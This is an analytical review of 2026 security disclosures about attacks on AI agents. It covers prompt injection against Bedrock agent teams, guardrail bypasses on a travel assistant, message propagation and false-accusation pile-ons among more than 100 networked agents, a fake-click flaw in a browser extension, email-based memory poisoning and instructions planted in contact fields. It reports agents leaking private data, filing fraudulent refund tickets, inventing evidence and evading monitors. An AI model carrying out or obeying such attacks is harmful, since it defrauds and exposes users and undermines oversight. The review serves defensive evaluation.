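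The attacker typed into the application's chat window as an ordinary user, so these were direct prompt injections. The attacker's text passed from the chat to the orchestrator or a router, then to a chosen sub-agent, and in one case to that agent's tool. The agents disclosed paraphrases of their instructions and descriptions of their tools, although the orchestrator's instructions forbade this. The solar agent also filed a fraudulent support ticket requesting a refund and free credits, and the tool's log recorded exactly the input the attacker had supplied.

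A ticket alone doesn't issue a payment. The attack may end there if an employee reads each ticket, but if another agent processes refunds, the attack path has one more step. The sample application can't show which setup a real company would have.

A team of agents on Bedrock can run in two modes. In one, the orchestrator handles every request. In the other, a router passes simple requests straight to a sub-agent, which answers the user directly. Unit 42 carried out attacks in both modes. A check that exists only in the orchestrator's instructions would miss requests the router sends straight to a sub-agent, so a customer who switches modes also changes the possible attack paths.

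The researchers had left off two built-in protections: a pre-processing step that classifies a request before the agents act on it, and Bedrock Guardrails, which filters inputs and outputs. Amazon suggested turning on the filter's protection against prompt attacks, and this stopped every attack in the study. Unit 42 and Amazon's security team also say pre-processing is effective when properly configured, but the published account includes a separate result only for the filter.

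Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, which puts the fault in the application's configuration. That conclusion is fair for these attacks, but nobody adapted them to the filter once it was on, and Unit 42 doesn't report how many attempts it made. The result supports turning the filter on but gives little reason to rely on it alone. Unit 42 also recommends that tools check their own inputs. A ticket tool that rejected refund requests in ordinary code would have prevented the fraudulent ticket even if the filter had missed the attack.

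### A travel agent with one guardrail

Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test of an agent with an input guardrail. Milliman, a consulting firm, built a fictional assistant for booking holidays in Cornwall. A prompted model screened each user message by topic, and an orchestrator then passed parts of the request to tools and data sources. DeepKeep, an AI security company, attacked the assistant through its public endpoint without seeing the code. An automated attacker ran many tests, and DeepKeep's researchers carried out the harder multi-turn attacks by hand.

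The guardrail refused requests that were plainly off topic but let similar ones through when the user connected them to travel. DeepKeep reported nine findings, including that the assistant disclosed the database query it had used, made so many tool calls that an outside service stopped responding to it, inserted false booking records and changed the structure of the hotel database.

Milliman sorts the findings by the OWASP list and states in its summary that attackers could bypass the guardrail across "virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy". But its table covers only six of the ten categories, and four of the nine findings concern tool misuse. No finding falls under identity abuse, the supply chain, communication between agents or cascading failures, and the last two matter most for attacks that pass through several agents.

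Some of the table's matches are also loose. Milliman lists a request that made the assistant write code under "unexpected code execution", but reports only that the assistant wrote the code, not that the code ran. It also lists an invented story about conflict between residents and tourists under "rogue agents". An organisation that used this table as proof of coverage would overestimate how much it had tested.

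The descriptions also leave some consequences uncertain. In one finding, the assistant told the attacker that it had added a free night, but Milliman doesn't say whether the booking changed. In another, it disclosed the booking details of a "supposed" third party, which may have been real or invented. A tester can settle both questions by comparing the database before and after the attack, which matters because false statements need a different fix from unauthorised changes.

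Milliman also tried an attack through the data, in which a hotel owner added a false official notice to the hotel's own database entry. When a later user asked which hotels were available, the assistant recommended only that one and reported that its competitors had lost their licences. The attacker needed only permission to edit one listing. Because the user's question was harmless, a guardrail that checks only the user's message would not have detected the attack.

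In response, Milliman tested DeepKeep's firewall at the point where user messages enter. It blocked 94% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests. Milliman doesn't say how many attacks it used or how it chose them. At these rates, if one request in 1,000 were an attack, the firewall would block about 42 legitimate requests for every attack it stopped. A firewall at that point would also miss the hotel owner's false notice. Milliman therefore recommends further checks on tool calls and outputs, but reports no test of them.

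### More than 100 agents on one platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) concerns agents that act for different people, whereas the Bedrock and Cornwall applications each belonged to a single organisation. The agents, more than 100 of them, ran on an internal Microsoft platform and used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. A timer woke each agent every few minutes. The agents posted in a forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, exchanged currency and traded goods. By the time of the test, they had been interacting for weeks and had formed relationships and reputations that a fresh simulation would lack.

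The attackers needed only to register agents or send messages on the platform. They crossed the boundary between one person's agent and another's, and produced four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What the attacker did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Sent one agent a message that sought private data and asked to be passed on | All six agents in the test group disclosed data and forwarded the message |
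| Amplification | Got one agent to post a false accusation and encouraged a few others to support it | 42 agents wrote 299 comments, some with invented evidence |
| Trust capture | Contacted agents from three accounts that vouched for one another | Many agents complied, and one added the attacker's text to its own instructions |
| Invisibility | Gave one agent a pretext for questioning another | The second agent disclosed its user's medical schedule and other personal details |

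In the propagation test, the message returned to the first agent after six hops and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes. It used over 100 model calls, which the platform charged to the agents' owners. A test of one agent could have recorded the disclosure and the forwarded message, but not the loop between agents or the resulting charges.

In the invisibility test, the intermediary wrote its own friendly questions instead of forwarding the attacker's request, and the target answered them over five messages. None of the messages the target received contained the attacker's words, so a filter checking them for known attack text would have found none. Someone would have had to trace the messages across both agents to discover the source, because neither agent could see the whole exchange.

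Single-agent tests can find some of the weak components behind these patterns. An agent that gives private data to a stranger's agent will probably also do so in a test with one scripted message, much like OpenAI's message-board test. Single-agent tests can't reproduce the loop or the pile-on, but Microsoft Research goes too far in writing that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of these patterns. A network test can show how far an attack spreads and what it costs.

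The platform's existing safeguards did not prevent the attacks. Agents had to wait 30 minutes between forum posts, but the circulating message spread by direct message until a limit on the number of actions an agent could take stopped it. A reputation system restricted the tools of agents with low scores. But in the amplification test, votes helped spread the false accusation, and an agent that objected received more downvotes than upvotes.

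A few agents began to warn others without being told to. One wrote a post about privacy that became popular, and other agents later used its language to refuse attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging for defence, but it makes the attacks harder to measure, because each one changed the agents that the next one targeted and the results therefore depend on the order of the tests. Resetting the agents' memories would make repeated tests comparable, but it would also remove the history that made the platform realistic.

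Microsoft ran both the platform and the test, so there was no outside vendor to respond. Microsoft recommends limits on how many times agents can pass a message on, quarantine for suspected outbreaks, checks that apparently separate accounts are independent, and records of which agent sent what to whom. The published account includes no tests of these measures and doesn't break down the failures by model.

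A later post by Microsoft describes malicious messages spreading through more than 100 agents, but the original report describes six agents and more than 100 model calls. The post also contrasts the network, where GPT-5 performed poorly, with a simulated marketplace, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to prompt injection. The models and attacks both differed, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of putting agents in a network.

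### A browser assistant and its neighbours

The link between two companies' products was the weak point in a case from July 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), written for The Next Web, gathered four disclosures from about ten days of that month. One, from Manifold Security, concerned Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which can read a user's mail and documents and act on web pages.

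Claude for Chrome runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks on them, but it didn't check whether a person had made the click. Another extension could therefore fake a click and use Claude's access to the user's accounts. According to TechRadar, an attacker could start nine tasks this way, including reading Gmail, opening Google Docs, checking the calendar and changing sales records.

Constantin writes that any extension the user installs could do this, but according to The Hacker News (2026), the other extension must be able to run a script on Claude's website. By default, Claude for Chrome asks for approval before it acts, so the user would have to accept a task they hadn't started. With "Act without asking" on, the task runs without approval. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale under the default setting and 9.6 with automatic action.

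In this attack, the software accepts a false click and gives Claude a task that its developer wrote. The model doesn't have to misread an instruction, so training it to resist prompt injection would not close the route, and a near-perfect score in a system card would not reveal it. Milliman cites a more damaging example of a conventional flaw from February 2026, when an autonomous agent used SQL injection to break into McKinsey's internal AI platform and extract 46.5 million chat messages.

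Anthropic had already fixed part of the problem after an earlier disclosure, called ClaudeBleed, by stopping other extensions from giving Claude arbitrary instructions and limiting them to the fixed tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) explains that this "changed what could be asked, but not who could ask it". The fix reduced the possible harm, but other extensions could still trigger the fixed tasks.

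Manifold reported the remaining flaw on 21 May, according to IANS Research's *Unpatched Claude for Chrome Flaw Could Give Attackers Access to Gmail, Calendar* (2026). On 7 July, 47 days and eight releases later, Manifold confirmed it was still exploitable. The security site OffSeq reports that Anthropic acknowledged the flaw and was tracking it as part of a broader issue. A wider redesign might explain the delay, but meanwhile users had to protect themselves by turning off automatic action and checking which extensions could reach Claude's site.

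### One email and a later conversation

Constantin's July round-up also covers poisoned memory. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, tests this kind of attack in detail on personal agents that keep notes between sessions. An outsider sends one email, and the agent reads it, stores a false fact or preference, and uses that memory in a later conversation. The attacker gets no feedback and doesn't know which model the victim uses.

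The researchers counted an attack as fully successful only if the agent saved the false memory, its reply gave the user no sign of this, and the memory affected a later session. Their benchmark, WhisperBench, delivers the malicious email among ordinary ones through a real mail protocol, then starts a new session with a question to which the false memory is relevant. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey followed an attack across sessions, a gap that WhisperBench partly fills.

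The researchers trained a small model to write the emails, training it against a local imitation of a personal agent. They tested the model on 56 cases held out of training. The agent read the mail either because a user had asked it to or during a scheduled run while the user was away.

| Model in the agent | Memory saved, user's request | Full success, user's request | Full success, scheduled run |
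|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89.3% | 76.8% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 75.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 71.4% | 80.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.8% | 48.2% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 42.9% | 75.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 98.2% | 21.4% | 78.6% |

All six models did worse in scheduled runs. With a user present, the attack's full success rate was lowest against MiniMax-M2.5, but that model saved the false memory most often. It tended to write its private reasoning into the reply, where the user could see what it was doing. This is poor protection because it works only if the user reads the reply and then removes the memory.

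Five familiar hand-written attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6. A team that tested only with those would have reported a 0% rate of full success against agents that failed in roughly half to nearly nine tenths of cases against the trained attacker. The trained attacker's attacks also worked on agent software other than the imitation used in training. When the researchers replaced GPT-5.4's memory files in OpenClaw with a separate database, 85.7% of attacks in scheduled runs still succeeded.

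Existing defences varied in effectiveness. A filter that inspected incoming email missed 91.6% of attacks. A monitor that examined the agent's whole record of actions missed 93.5% in OpenClaw but only 40.4% in the agent that ran on Claude.

A simpler measure, telling the agent in the user's request to report what it had checked and done, made the attack much easier to notice. Full success in OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, but the agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases. Reporting gives the user a chance to undo the damage but does little to prevent it, and in a scheduled run there may be nobody to read the report. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend asking the user to confirm sensitive changes to memory and recording where each memory came from. A security team could also use that record to find everything that one email had added.

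The mail software and the personal agents were real, but the users were invented and everything ran in isolated containers. The email was already in the inbox when the tests began, so a spam filter could not remove it. Each agent also started from a clean set of files, without the months of notes that might contradict or bury a false one. For the Claude models, the researchers built their own agent from Anthropic's development kit, so the rates for Claude were not measured on a product that Anthropic sells. Every later question concerned the poisoned subject, so the success rates cover only cases where the user eventually asks about it.

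The researchers say they will report their findings to the developers of the affected agents and models before formal publication. Their paper includes no vendor response.

### What counts as a repair

OpenClaw's developers did respond to a different disclosure. The Hacker News (2026) reported in June that the security company Imperva had planted instructions in the details attached to shared contacts and locations. OpenClaw put these details into the body of the model's input, where they could pass for part of the conversation. In a test with a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent downloaded and ran a script from Imperva's server. The harm would be greatest if the agent ran outside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what its programs can reach.

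OpenClaw's repair moved these fields into a separate channel for untrusted data. This addresses the entry point for every such message, not only for the wording Imperva used. A model may still follow an instruction it reads there, for the reasons David C gives.

Imperva also planted instructions in an ordinary image, but the attack failed, probably because developers have trained models to resist this well-known method. A tester who tried only the image might have concluded that OpenClaw handled shared content safely. Imperva found that other personal agents handled contact details the same way, so the developers of those agents had reason to check their products, even though the published fix was for OpenClaw.

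A vendor can verify the repair of a conventional flaw fairly directly. For example, Claude for Chrome should reject an imitated click every time. If the repair depends on a model's judgement, the vendor needs to run repeated trials, try new variants of the attack and check that ordinary tasks still work. It should also test the same boundary with other senders and settings, as the ClaudeBleed repair shows.

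Repairs also reach users at different speeds. A company that runs a service can update it for every customer, but people who run their own copy of OpenClaw stay exposed until they install the new version. An update may not remove a false memory that an attack has already planted. Unless someone finds and deletes that memory, the next session will start with it.

### What disclosures leave out

Each of these publications shows that an attack path exists under stated conditions, but none measures how common it is in use. Unit 42, Microsoft and Milliman don't report how many attacks they tried and abandoned, and the memory study's success rates come from deliberately chosen cases. Claude for Chrome's CVSS scores measure severity, so a score of 9.6 doesn't mean an attack is likely.

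Estimating how many people were exposed to the Claude for Chrome flaw would require knowing how many used automatic action and how many of those had also installed a malicious extension with access to Claude's site. Anthropic may know the first number but would have trouble finding the second. The two numbers together would still not show how many attackers knew about the flaw.

Security companies also choose what to publish. Palo Alto Networks, DeepKeep and Imperva sell protection against the kinds of attacks they describe, and a report that a product withstood every attack would bring them less attention and probably fewer customers. Unit 42 did report that Amazon's own filter stopped its attacks, but disclosures are still a poor sample of products. Four successful attacks in ten days could mean that four teams tried and all succeeded, or that hundreds tried and the rest had nothing to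 announce.

Reports are more informative when they include the products that resisted attack. *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes a test of seven popular AI browsers in which researchers got four to disclose personal data. The other three withstood these researchers' attacks but may still be vulnerable to others. Four in seven is not the share of users at risk, because the browsers were chosen for popularity and the count weights them equally regardless of how many people use each one.

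The public record may also omit serious flaws that are still open, because researchers often wait for a repair before they publish and some bug bounty programmes require confidentiality. A product with no disclosures may be secure, untested, or awaiting a fix for a flaw already reported. Vendors could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how many valid reports they received, how long repairs took and whether they found signs of real attacks.
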